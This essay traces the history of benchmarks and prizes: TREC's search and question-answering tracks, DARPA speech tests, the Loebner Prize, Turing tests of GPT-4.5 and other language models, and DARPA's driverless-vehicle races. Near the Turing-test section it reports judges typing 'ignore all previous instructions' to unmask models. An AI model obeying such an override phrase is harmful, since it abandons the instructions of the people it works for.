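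Scores still had plenty of room to rise when NIST dropped the task, so saturation doesn't explain the decision. The scale on Voorhees's chart of the SMART results stops at 0.5, half the maximum for mean average precision. NIST doesn't seem to have been seeking better headlines either, because it was giving up a task on which it could show that systems had doubled in effectiveness. The official reason fits the facts well enough. A test collection is expensive to make and nearly free to reuse, so once eight existed, a ninth was worth less than the first one for a new task.

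One of the new tasks was web search. David Hawking, who ran the web track in 2000, describes a collection of 1.69 million pages that the organizers had engineered to contain many links between sites and to be fairly easy to process. They took the topics from the logs of real search engines. The track was meant to test whether links help a system find pages about a subject. The design gave link-based methods a good chance, but no entrant could show a significant benefit from them. This result appears in the first paragraph of the track's report, although it would have disappointed an organizer who needed a success.

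### The question-answering track

The question-answering track began in 1999 and asked systems for a short piece of text containing the answer, while other tracks asked for a list of documents. The best systems answered about 70% of the questions in the first year (TREC-8) and about 65% in the second (TREC-9). *The TREC Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) nevertheless calls the second result a very significant improvement. The first year's questions were made up for the test, while the second year's came from real users. A made-up question can be easier if its writer has the answer in front of them and borrows its words, because a program can then find the answer by matching words.

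Whether systems improved depends on how much harder the new questions were, and nobody published results for the same system on both the old and new questions. The 65% came from one system, Southern Methodist University's Falcon, while NIST reports that the next best systems in TREC-9 answered about 42%.

The formula gives a rough estimate if we assume that the runners-up in the second year were exactly as able as the best systems of the first. The drop from 70% to 42% would then mean the questions became about 1.17 harder on the ability scale. Falcon, which answered 65% of the harder questions, would have answered about 86% of the old ones. If instead the two sets of questions were equally hard, Falcon was slightly worse than the previous year's best. The estimate of 86% depends on the first assumption, which seems much closer to the truth because it's unlikely that nearly every group got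 much worse in a year.

The organizers changed the questions before scores reached saturation, since 70% still left a lot of room for improvement. *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering*, a plan by Burger, Cardie and colleagues (2003), explains why. The organizers made the first test simple so that people would enter and do well, because simplicity was "the only way of having Q&A take off". The test was a great success, which immediately raised the question of what the scores meant: "But how successful we really are?"

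Nineteen people wrote the plan. Most came from universities and companies, one was from NIST, and one had a CIA address. Two were from Southern Methodist University, whose system had won, so the university had a say in how hard the next tests would be. The plan sorts questioners into four levels, from the casual questioner to the professional information analyst, and its goal was to serve the analyst within five years. It rates the difficulty of dozens of research problems as 1, 2 or 3 for each year, and nearly all reach 3 by 2005.

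| Year | What the plan would newly require |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Combining facts from several documents, and admitting when there is no answer |
| 2002 | Answering a series of questions about one subject |
| 2003 | Writing the answer in the system's own words and justifying it |
| 2004 | Summarizing one or more documents to answer a broad question |
| 2005 | Expert questions, such as how likely the Federal Reserve is to raise interest rates |

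The committee set this schedule before anyone knew the scores, so it could hardly have been a response to saturation. The committee worked backward from what intelligence analysts needed. ARDA, a research office in the Department of Defense, was one of TREC's sponsors in 2000, and a program called AQUAINT paid for American research on question answering from 2001 to 2008. The researchers' own ambitions matched what the sponsors needed.

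The real tests moved more slowly. By 2003 a system had to return exactly the answer to a factual question, with no extra words, and name a document that supported it. If the collection contained no answer, it had to say so. The test also included lists and definitions. One question asked for the names of chewing gums. If the assessors know of eight gums, and a system returns ten names of which four are correct and different, its precision is 4/10 and its recall is 4/8. The score is

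F = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44

In 2004 the TREC question answering track grouped its questions into series, each about one person, organization or thing. The series on Franz Kafka included questions about where he was born, when "he" was born, his ethnic background and the books he wrote. It ended with a definition question, which asked for anything else of interest about him. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees explains that the test needed more definition questions, and ending each series with one added them. In 2003 two systems' scores on these questions had to differ by 0.1 before anyone could be 95% confident that one system was better, and few pairs differed by that much. Voorhees presents it as an additional benefit that systems now had to keep track of what "he" referred to.

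The factual questions still separated the systems in 2004, when the best system answered 77% of them, the second best 64% and the tenth 21%. According to the plan, systems should by then have been writing summaries of the safety of commercial flights. They couldn't do this, so a test that followed the plan would have separated very few of them. The committee had allowed for such a shortfall, describing its ambitious program as a good starting point for scaling back.

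Even the simpler question series took a lot of work to prepare. NIST's staff edited the assessors' questions heavily, because most of them had to have an answer in the collection. As a result, the published series no longer reflected what the assessors had wanted to know.

Dang, Lin and Kelly write in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* that the track had "steadily expanded both the type and difficulty" of its questions. To discourage work on factual questions, which it had tested for many years, the track cut their weight from half of the final score in 2004 to a third in 2006. Systems also had to give the most recent answer in the collection, because Dang and colleagues wanted the test to resemble real use. Earlier, a system asked to name the president of the United States could answer "Ronald Reagan" if it cited an article from 1987.

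That year NIST also tried a more forgiving way of scoring the open-ended questions. Under the old method, an assessor labeled each fact about a subject as vital or merely acceptable, and a system that found no vital facts got zero. On many questions, at least half the systems got zero. For the new method, NIST collected nine sets of judgments and gave each fact more weight the more often it was judged vital. This raised 16.4% of the question scores from zero.

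NIST scored the same answers with both the old and new methods and published the comparison. Without it, the new scores could have looked like the result of an organizer making the test easier to get better results. The ranking of systems by average score hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.987. The main benefit of the new method was that developers could see differences between answers that had all scored zero under the old one.

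A group of researchers who met in 2008, many of them from IBM, doubted that all this had produced much general progress. In *Towards the Open Advancement of Question Answering Systems*, Ferrucci, Nyberg and colleagues (2009) observe that scores tended to drop sharply whenever TREC introduced a new type of question. They suggest that entrants had tuned their systems too closely to each year's task. They also say that sponsors had trouble telling which techniques worked.

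Ferrucci and colleagues hoped to start new research programs, so they had a reason to find fault with the old one. IBM's best entry had answered only 31% of the factual questions in 2004. The drop they describe is also what we would see if the new questions were harder. To separate the two explanations, somebody could have run the 2004 systems on the factual questions from 1999, since that type of question remained in use. Running the old systems on the new tasks would have been more difficult, because a program built to return a snippet of text can't produce a list of chewing gums. SMART's bridging runs were easier to do because the ad hoc task always required a ranked list.

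### From read sentences to conversations

Speech recognition went through a similar series of tests under Charles Wayne's program at DARPA. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a slide that reproduces a 1999 NIST chart, begins in 1988 with people reading sentences aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Other tests used spontaneous flight queries and Wall Street Journal articles read aloud, the latter with vocabularies of 5,000 and then 20,000 words. Later tests used news broadcasts, which include music, noise and interruptions, and telephone conversations between people.

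The broadcast tests ran from 1996 to 1999, according to NIST's list of its speech evaluations. In *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported that the lowest word error rate fell to 13.5% that year from 16.2% the year before. Some of this reduction of a sixth may be due to differences between the two years' recordings. A separate contest limited processing time to ten times the length of the recording, and the lowest error rate there was 16.1%, about the same as the previous year's best result without that limit.

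In 2002 NIST started a new series of speech tests, which its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes year by year. The first test covered broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings in English. By the fall of 2004 the series also covered broadcasts and calls in Mandarin and Arabic, and from 2005 it concentrated on meetings. In some tasks, systems had to identify who had spoken when, as well as what they had said.

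Saturation explains the early moves to harder tests best. Sentences read from a small vocabulary were the easiest material on the chart, and Wayne followed the logic of the formula when he planned to replace them in 1991. Saturation explains the later moves less well, because a system that gets one word in seven wrong has not saturated a broadcast test, and error rates on telephone speech were even higher.

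The sponsors' needs explain more of the later history. The three languages NIST tested in 2004 were also the three in Wayne's EARS program. Although NIST sponsored the series itself, the match is too close to be a coincidence. English telephone calls were hard enough to tell two speech recognizers apart, so few people would choose Arabic ones for that purpose alone. In the late 1990s NIST had also begun to test whether transcripts were good enough to use. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, by Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus, describes how the broadcast tests expanded from counting wrong words to finding recordings and following news stories.

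The chart also shows how DARPA could make its tests harder without appearing to go backward. Each kind of speech has its own line. A harder test starts a new line high on the page and leaves the old ones unchanged, so readers are less likely to mistake a harder test for a worse system. Starting high also leaves more room to show improvement. Error rates are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a reduction from 40% to 20% looks as impressive as one from 4% to 2%.

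Separate lines are honest, and a logarithmic scale is a sensible choice for errors that shrink by a steady percentage. Both also suited a manager who needed to show progress. With a new line every few years, the chart kept showing progress after individual lines had flattened. A sponsor who wants visible progress may therefore be happy to have harder tests, as long as the results go on a chart like this one.

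### Leaving the user out

TREC made search harder in many ways, but it mostly left out the difficulty that comes from the person searching. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, worked on some entrants' teams and served on TREC's program committee for much of its life. In *Meta-reflections on TREC* (2005), she describes TREC's method as "heavy abstraction from system environments". A user is represented only by a written request and judgments about which documents are relevant. The test leaves out who the user is, what the information is for and what the user already knows.

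Results from the interactive track suggest that testing with a single query leaves out something useful that people do when they search. People in that track searched on some of the 1995 ad hoc topics, trying one query after another. Harman reports that they found an average of 13 relevant documents per topic that were missing from the pool from the other tasks. About 15% of the new documents they contributed were relevant, compared with 8.5% of those in the main ad hoc pool.

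The web track's failure to find any benefit from links may be another example. Its searches were for pages about a subject, but many people use web search engines to find one particular page, such as a company's home page, and links may help more with that. TREC later added searches for home pages, but commercial search engines had already been handling them for years. Sparck Jones mentions the view that the market tests web search better than any laboratory could, with Google as the obvious example.

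The main argument for leaving users out is that systems are easier to compare without them. If ten people try one system and ten others try its rival, differences between the people can hide a difference between the systems. People also learn during the test, so no one can repeat it with the same people under the same conditions. A fixed collection has neither problem. Once the assessors have finished, a researcher can test a new idea in an afternoon, and the SMART group could run a version from 1992 on topics from 1999. Voorhees defends the simplified task as necessary though not sufficient, because a system that can't put relevant documents near the top of a list won't be much use to anyone.

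Sparck Jones largely accepts this defense. She credits TREC with showing, on a very large scale, that simple statistical methods work on many kinds of text. She also suggests that a test without users suits web search better than it first appears to, because search engines of that time had little information about the person searching. But she objects to how long TREC stayed with one kind of problem. By 2002 it had run 18 different tasks, most of them still versions of finding documents about a subject. She thought researchers should move on more quickly to the work people do with documents once they have found them.

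## How the Loebner Prize made the Turing test easier

Unlike TREC, which mostly left people out of its tests, the Turing test depends on the opinions of human judges. In the version that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing argued that if judges can't tell, we should treat the computer as intelligent.

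The first public contest based on the Turing test took place in 1991. Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theater equipment, had promised $100,000 to the first program that passed. Robert Epstein, a psychologist, organized the contest through the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee that ran it. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, served as a referee and then criticized the whole contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

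Loebner's only two conditions were that a contest be held every year and that somebody win a prize each time. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he explains that the guaranteed award was meant to attract entrants, who would compete against one another and not against "someone's idea of the perfect program". He wasn't worried that the early winners would be primitive. According to Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993), he had 75 bronze medals cast for future winners.

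### Giving the programs a chance

The committee spent almost two years on the rules. Its members knew that no program of the day could pass Turing's version of the test, and they made several changes to give the programs what Shieber calls "a fighting chance".

The Loebner Prize's most important change to the Turing test was to limit each conversation to one topic, which was posted at the terminal for the judge to see. The entrants chose their own topics, so a program might only have to talk about dry martinis, for example. The committee also banned judges from using "trickery or guile". They had to talk as they would to another person, so they couldn't type nonsense to see what reply they got.

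The committee advertised for judges in a newspaper, asking for little more than typing ability, and picked people with no special knowledge of computers. Experts would have recognized the usual programming tricks.

The scoring guaranteed that some program would win. Each judge ranked all the terminals from least to most human, and the program with the best typical rank took the prize, even if it ranked below every person. Judges also drew a line in their rankings between the terminals they thought were computers and those they thought were people. The line showed which terminals each judge had misidentified, but it didn't affect the prize.

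Ranking the programs was enough to meet Loebner's two conditions. A judge who immediately spots every program can still say which was the least bad, so the contest could choose a winner without the other rules. Those rules might have made the ranking less arbitrary, but their stated purpose was to help the programs pass for people.

### What happened in 1991

The contest took place on November 8 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Ten judges were supposed to spend about 15 minutes with each of six programs and four people. Some rented computers did not work, and after almost two hours the committee went ahead with only two of the four people. It also cut each conversation to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Shorter conversations make it harder to tell a program from a person, so the wish for publicity made the test easier to pass.

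On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. The best program, by Joseph Weintraub, won $1,500. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. A program that discussed relationship problems fooled two judges, and another that imitated a seven-year-old fooled one judge. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

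The programs were not good, and many used the methods of ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out key words and turns people's sentences into questions. When one judge complained that Weintraub's program was being difficult, it repeated the complaint with the pronouns scrambled.

Audience members could watch the conversations on large screens and talk to one another, and very few were fooled. Only five of the 77 who returned a form labeled Weintraub's program human. Those who ranked all the terminals agreed with the judges about the top three, but on average they ranked the other five programs equally. Even with all the help the contest gave the programs, it showed little difference between most of them.

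Shieber quotes the newspaper headline "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, until Dennett threatened to sue. In a speech after the event, however, Epstein said that the field had made little progress in 25 years.

### Shieber's case against the prize

Shieber thought both conclusions were wrong, and he began with the reasoning behind Turing's test. People show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person there must be intelligent too. This reasoning holds only if the conversation can be about anything. A judge who can move between topics such as arithmetic, grief and cooking can check almost any human ability, but fooling a judge who has to stick to one topic, such as dry martinis, proves very little.

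He also argued that narrowing the subject does not necessarily make the task easy. A computer can carry out a financial task such as withdrawing money from an account, but talking sensibly about the subject of finance may take as much understanding as talking about anything else.

The boundaries of a topic were also unclear. Before the contest, the referees discussed what a judge could ask about Washington, DC, if the rule was to say only what you might say to a stranger on a plane. Asking whether the city had a zoo was clearly acceptable, but one referee thought a question about marmosets in that zoo should be ruled out as off topic. During the contest, somebody asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees worried about whether the question was still about Shakespeare.

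The ban on trickery especially protected the winner. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules banned both methods. Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to drastically overestimate computers.

Weintraub's choice of topic, whimsical conversation, made his program even harder to identify as a program. Whimsy is a style rather than a subject, and it allows irrelevant answers. Judges could take nonsense as whimsy, and any answer that happened to make sense seemed human. Shieber compares the program to PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists could not tell PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients, partly because real paranoid patients also give unresponsive answers.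 Shieber admired Weintraub's loophole and thought he deserved to win.

Shieber's last objection was to awarding the prize every year. He asks readers to imagine a prize founded in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight, with a yearly contest and a guaranteed winner. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil, the wing shape that gives lift, before the next contest, so everybody builds bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human flight. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will eventually help people fly but wouldn't have won him any of the contests.

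In Shieber's view, a prize works when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current technology, as with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight. The Loebner Prize met neither condition. The second contest, in 1992, supported his view. The number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same method, this time on the topic "men vs. women". He won a third time in a row on "liberal or conservative", according to Education Week's *Answers* (1994).

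Shieber made a similar criticism of the Message Understanding Conferences, which ran DARPA's form-filling tests. He wrote that entrants had been moving toward cruder methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates, because these suited the restricted task. He concluded that any test easy enough for current systems will reward clever engineering more than scientific discovery.

He gives no scores to support this, and the charge seems weaker here than against Loebner's contest. A program that fills in a form correctly by spotting key words is useful to an intelligence analyst, while one that fools a judge with whimsical nonsense is useful to no one. Shieber proposed instead an occasional award for important discoveries, chosen by a committee. This would avoid rewarding tricks but bring back the reliance on eminent people's opinions that DARPA's tests had reduced.

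### The replies

One of Shieber's narrower points was that the judges knew at least two terminals were human. After the breakdown exactly two were, so anyone who took Clay for a computer had to count a program as human to reach the minimum. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two mistakes, and that two judges had ignored the instruction anyway. He added that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one of the people. This is his best point, because the minimum can't explain a ranking. Shieber attributed those rankings to the whimsical topic.

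Epstein also claimed that Turing would have made the same change to the test if he had been alive. Turing chose conversation because it could cover almost any human activity, so this is hard to believe.

Dennett conceded more, telling Shieber that the contest wouldn't teach anyone much about AI for a long time, though it might teach something about social psychology. Shieber objected that the contest was not a controlled experiment. Years later, in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, Dennett called the contest "a truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test.

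Loebner defended the springs by arguing that an annual contest would let entrants work on long-term ideas and still have a prize to win at the end. He added that research on springs might have had unexpected benefits, such as a more comfortable coach for Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the ride to Vienna had hurt his backside. The first argument is reasonable, but a prize of about $2,000 wouldn't pay for ten years of work, and tricks would keep winning in the meantime.

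### The rules after the committee resigned

After Shieber's article appeared in 1994, Dennett and other committee members tried to change the contest so that programs would first have to do technical exercises, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Only those that did well would go on to the conversations. Loebner refused, and Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reports that the committee resigned together.

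The proposal would have made the contest a better test of language understanding and suited professional researchers. In a passage quoted in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, Dennett says it would have eliminated most of the hobbyists and made the contest "not too embarrassing to lose". Without the proposal, a laboratory that entered risked losing to an amateur whose program relied on tricks.

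The 1995 contest dropped the topic limit, which Loebner (2003) later called a "horrible rule". *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997), by the programmer Jason Hutchens, reports that judges could now ask trick questions and type nonsense, and that all the judges worked in the computer industry, most as journalists. The programs did considerably worse, but Weintraub still won, so the contest could produce a winner without the rules that had protected the programs.

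Some entrants found their own ways to limit the conversation. Thomas Whalen had won in 1994 with a program that answered questions on one subject. For 1995, he gave his program the character of a barely literate cleaner who didn't read newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner was in trouble with his boss and kept trying to talk about it. The judges preferred to talk about subjects of their own, and Whalen lost.

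Hutchens wrote HeX, his main program for the 1996 contest, in a month to show how futile the contest was. He studied transcripts of earlier contests, gave HeX witty answers to the judges' usual tricks, and made sure it never repeated itself word for word. HeX won. He also entered MegaHAL, which he expected to come last. It chose each word according to how often that word had followed the previous two in its training text. MegaHAL was a crude relative of today's language models, which also learn from the statistics of text. Shieber therefore seems to have been right that a promising idea can look hopeless in a yearly contest.

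Loebner made the $100,000 prize harder to win, recalling in an email that he required the winning program to handle sound and pictures as well once the committee had gone (Loebner, 2001). Hutchens complained that this was far beyond any existing program and removed the main reason to enter. The yearly prize still didn't require a program to pass anything. By 2003 there was also a $25,000 prize for a more limited test.

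The Cambridge Center, which organized the contest, had a small financial reason to hope that nobody passed. Loebner had given it $125,000, and it could keep the interest until a program won the main prize. But by the end of 2001 it was offering to give the money back, so the interest evidently wasn't worth the trouble of working with him.

The guaranteed prize eventually attracted entrants, including more than 40 in 2002, according to Salon, but their quality was doubtful. *Loebner Prize* (2019) describes how Loebner screened three programs for the 2007 contest with questions such as what a hammer is for and whether a train is faster than a plane.

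The time allowed also varied. In 1993, judges had two conversations at each terminal, totaling 18 minutes. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) puts the conversations that year at about 15 minutes. Conversations became longer again from 2010. Loebner died in 2016. The last contest took place in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000.

### How a forecast became a pass mark

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would make the wrong identification at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about progress, not the test's pass criterion.

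In 2014 the University of Reading organized a contest in London, unconnected with the Loebner Prize, that used Turing's prediction as its pass mark. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports that a program would pass if judges took it for a human more than 30% of the time. According to the university, the contest had 30 judges and five programs, and each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes.

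The winner was Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. This persona made its odd answers and poor English easier to excuse. It convinced ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, and the organizers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. Vladimir Veselov, who led the team that built the program, was more modest, saying in RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014) that it simply imitates a human and "doesn't answer trick questions".

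Goostman passed by one judge, since nine out of 30 would have been exactly 30%. It had scored 29% in a similar contest in 2012, according to WordDisk's *Eugene Goostman*. With 30 judges, chance alone moves a score by about nine percentage points, so the two results are effectively the same, but only the later one produced headlines about a historic pass.

The pass mark was also very low. Weintraub's program would have passed by the same standard in 1991, when it convinced half the judges in conversations two minutes longer than Goostman's, although the old rules gave it more help. The organizers of Goostman's test took the number from a prediction Turing had published 64 years earlier. They chose to treat it as a pass mark, which let them announce a historic success on the 60th anniversary of his death.

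### Tests of language models

Later experiments used controls that the contests had lacked. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge talk for five minutes to either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore beat the 50% expected from guessing but fell short of the rate for real people, and either could serve as the pass mark.

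The same researchers removed this ambiguity in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge talked to a person and a program side by side and had to choose which was the person. Every win for the program is a loss for the person, so a 50% win rate means judges can't tell them apart. The judges were students and paid online participants, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

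| Program | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human | Above 30%? | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% | No | No |

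Two models that judges could usually identify as machines would have met the 30% pass mark used in 2014. ELIZA would have come close, since it won 20 of 73 games among the online participants and needed only two more wins to exceed 30%.

The successful character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five sets of instructions and seven models, so the 73% is a result for a well-prepared model rather than an ordinary chatbot. Like Weintraub's jester and Whalen's cleaner, the character was a human invention. But these judges could ask about anything, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

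Even a 50% mark can be too easy if a program passes whenever its score is not significantly below 50%, because smaller experiments are then easier to pass. GPT-4.5 with basic instructions won 42% of its 76 games against online participants, close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. The same percentage in 300 games would have been a clear failure. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by checking that judges could reliably spot ELIZA and by testing whether the models scored significantly above 50%. GPT-4.5 did so in both groups when it played the character, while LLaMa did so only with the online participants.

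The seven-minute limit had been one of the weaknesses of the 1991 contest, and five minutes is even shorter. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Models passed as human in these longer conversations too, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish experiment from May 2026 in which each judge's question went to both a person and a language model. Both answers appeared at the same moment, so judges couldn't use typing speed to tell them apart. Judges guessed which one was human after every question, not just once at the end. The model passed, but only 36 people completed the experiment, and repeated guesses by one judge are less informative than the same number from different judges.

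The judges in the three-party test were free to use the trickery that the 1991 rules had banned, but few did. They made small talk in 61% of games. Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who did this may simply have been more skillful.

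## How DARPA set the course, time limit and prize for its vehicle races

The Loebner Prize paid somebody every year, but many technology prizes pay only when someone completes a set task, so the sponsor might wait decades or never pay at all. If the task is too easy, the sponsor pays for something that would have happened anyway, and if it's too hard, sensible people don't try.

Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, seems to have judged this well. In 1959 he offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. Shieber points out that nobody was actively trying to build one at the time, so the prize had the clear purpose of getting people to start. The task also met Shieber's other condition for a good prize, because it was just beyond the technology of the time. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics and the human body well enough to win without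 new science, and a team led by Paul MacCready did so in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor.

Shieber contrasts this with a prize the Paris newspaper La Justice offered for flying nonstop to Versailles and back under human power. Nobody ever won that prize. At the time, a flight of one meter at a height of ten centimeters was enough to win a different one.

It's hard to tell in advance which tasks are just beyond current technology. The Kremer prize went unclaimed for 18 years, and after ten years a critic could reasonably have said that Kremer had made the same mistake as La Justice. DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles looked like a similar mistake until several vehicles finished the second race.

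### The race that nobody finished

In a defense law for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The law referred to "remotely controlled" technology, but Anthony Tether, the DARPA director whom researchers remembered for demanding metrics every year, wanted vehicles that could drive themselves. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* (2006), more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes by 2002. Tether announced the Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave Desert, for March 2004.

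The prize was $1 million. The law that let DARPA give prizes, reproduced in a DARPA (2006) report to Congress, required a senior Pentagon official to approve anything larger. DARPA may therefore have chosen the amount more for convenience than because of any estimate of what the task was worth.

An April 2003 version of DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* set a time limit of ten hours. DARPA had revised the rules after hearing from potential entrants, and it listed this limit among four main changes. The other three saved entrants trouble or money, for example by having DARPA supply the emergency-stop system, so the new time limit was probably more generous too. DARPA also promised that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get past everything on the route, so entrants had to automate the driving but didn't need to invent a new kind of vehicle.

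The chief judge could also change the rules at any time, partly to exclude anyone who found a way to win without the technical achievement DARPA wanted. In a chatbot contest, a judge with the same power would soon have excluded Joseph Weintraub's whimsical program.

*Racing Toward Robotics* (Lawlor, 2004) reports that officials first estimated the course at 200 to 250 miles. The final course, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, was 142 miles long. The shorter distance lowered the average speed needed to finish in ten hours from at least 20 miles per hour to about 14. Officials had also considered straight stretches of 20 to 30 miles at each end, which would have been easy driving, but the final course had seven turns in the first three miles.

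Twenty teams came to a speedway to qualify on a 1.3-mile test course. News reports at the time said that only seven completed it and that the judges admitted eight more that had come close. The total matches Lawlor's count of 15 teams admitted, though Lawlor also writes that every vehicle had to complete the course. The news reports are plausible because, according to Route Fifty's *Grand Challenge Wrapup*, the runs were mostly a safety check. Admitting weak vehicles gave DARPA more vehicles to show reporters at the start without making the desert course easier. It also helped the research, since the Golem Group struggled to qualify and then drove 5.2 miles, the fourth-best distance.

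Two teams withdrew just before the start, and only eight vehicles left the starting area. The best, a Hummer from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course. It lost its forward sensors in a collision, drifted off the road and got stuck on a rock, and its tires caught fire as it tried to drive free. DARPA declared the race over before noon.

After the first race ended without a winner, Tether told reporters, "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." The April 2003 rules, written almost a year earlier, support him. They promised to repeat the race about once a year until somebody won or the legal authority for prizes expired in September 2007. Lawlor also reports that officials never expected anyone to finish the first time.

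Tether wanted to interest engineers in the problem, and the race did this well. He said it would have cost about $13 million if someone had won the prize, and estimated that the teams' work was worth at least four or five times as much. His estimate looks generous, since it comes to about half a million dollars for each of the 106 teams that applied, and the Red Team, apparently the biggest spender, put an estimated $3 million into its vehicle. One of the best entries came from a team of two people, and the Golem Group's leader paid for much of its truck with winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But even half of Tether's figure would have been a good return, at least twice the cost of the race.

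### Comparing the two desert courses

DARPA held the second race in October 2005, almost 19 months after the first. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. DARPA's report to Congress calls the teams' improvement, from completing 5% of the route to finishing it, the lead news story. It describes both courses as difficult but does not compare them.

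| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Average speed needed | 14.2 mph | 13.2 mph |
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Climb | Reportedly more | Reportedly less |
| Roads and turns | Reportedly wider roads, far fewer curves | Corridor 3 to 30 meters wide, more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees |
| Hardest section | Began about 5 miles in | Near the end |
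| Points on the route file | About 2,000 | 2,935 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | Finished in 6 h 53 min |

The narrower roads and more frequent turns made the second course harder, since a vehicle that strayed a little could end up in soft sand or hit a utility pole. Most of the other differences made it easier. In *The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge*, a collection of papers by the teams, Buehler, Iagnemma and Singh (2007) write that the race "was made manageable" because DARPA removed obstacles from the vehicles' path and gave the finalists dense, precise satellite-navigation data for the route.

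On average, the 2004 file marked a point every 375 feet and the 2005 file one every 237 feet. With points that close together, a vehicle didn't have to work out which way to go. In the two hours between receiving the file and the start, the Red Team had 13 people edit the route, using satellite pictures and scans from nearly 3,000 miles of driving in the desert.

All this help seemed at odds with DARPA's stated purpose. DARPA wrote in its 2003 rules that future combat vehicles would have to manage without road signs or "pre-programmed routes". Yet it supplied a route for both races, and described the route in more detail for the second.

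The vehicles still had to sense the road for themselves. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, found that the official corridor matched the real road poorly in Beer Bottle Pass, the narrow mountain road near the finish. They think a vehicle relying only on the corridor's points would probably not have made it through.

The order of the terrain also mattered. In 2004 the road became steep and narrow after about five miles, and the four best vehicles stopped soon afterward. The 2005 course began on flat ground, where Stanley reached its top speed of 38 miles per hour before mile six. DARPA told Congress that all but one of the 23 vehicles had beaten the best distance from 2004, and called this "a significant accomplishment". Beating that distance is weak evidence of progress, because most of the vehicles did so before reaching any mountains. The five that drove all 132 miles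 are much better evidence.

The slowest of the four official finishers took 7 hours and 30 minutes. The fifth vehicle, a 15-ton truck called TerraMax, took 12 hours and 51 minutes, including a second day of driving. Any time limit between those times would have produced the same four finishers. A limit of six and a half hours would have left the prize unclaimed, although a perfect run under DARPA's speed limits would have taken about six hours.

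Overall, the 2005 course was probably somewhat easier for a driverless vehicle, despite the extra turns.

### How much better engineering explains

An easier course would not have produced a winner in 2004. Four of the eight vehicles that left the starting area stopped within 1.3 miles, well before the steep section. TerraMax, which entered both races, veered slightly off the path in 2004, and sensor data overwhelmed its computer. It could not determine its position and backed up.

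This kind of unreliability can disappear quickly. In Stanford's records, the average distance Stanley drove before a person had to take over rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Before the qualifying event that fall, Stanley drove its last 418 test miles without a failure.

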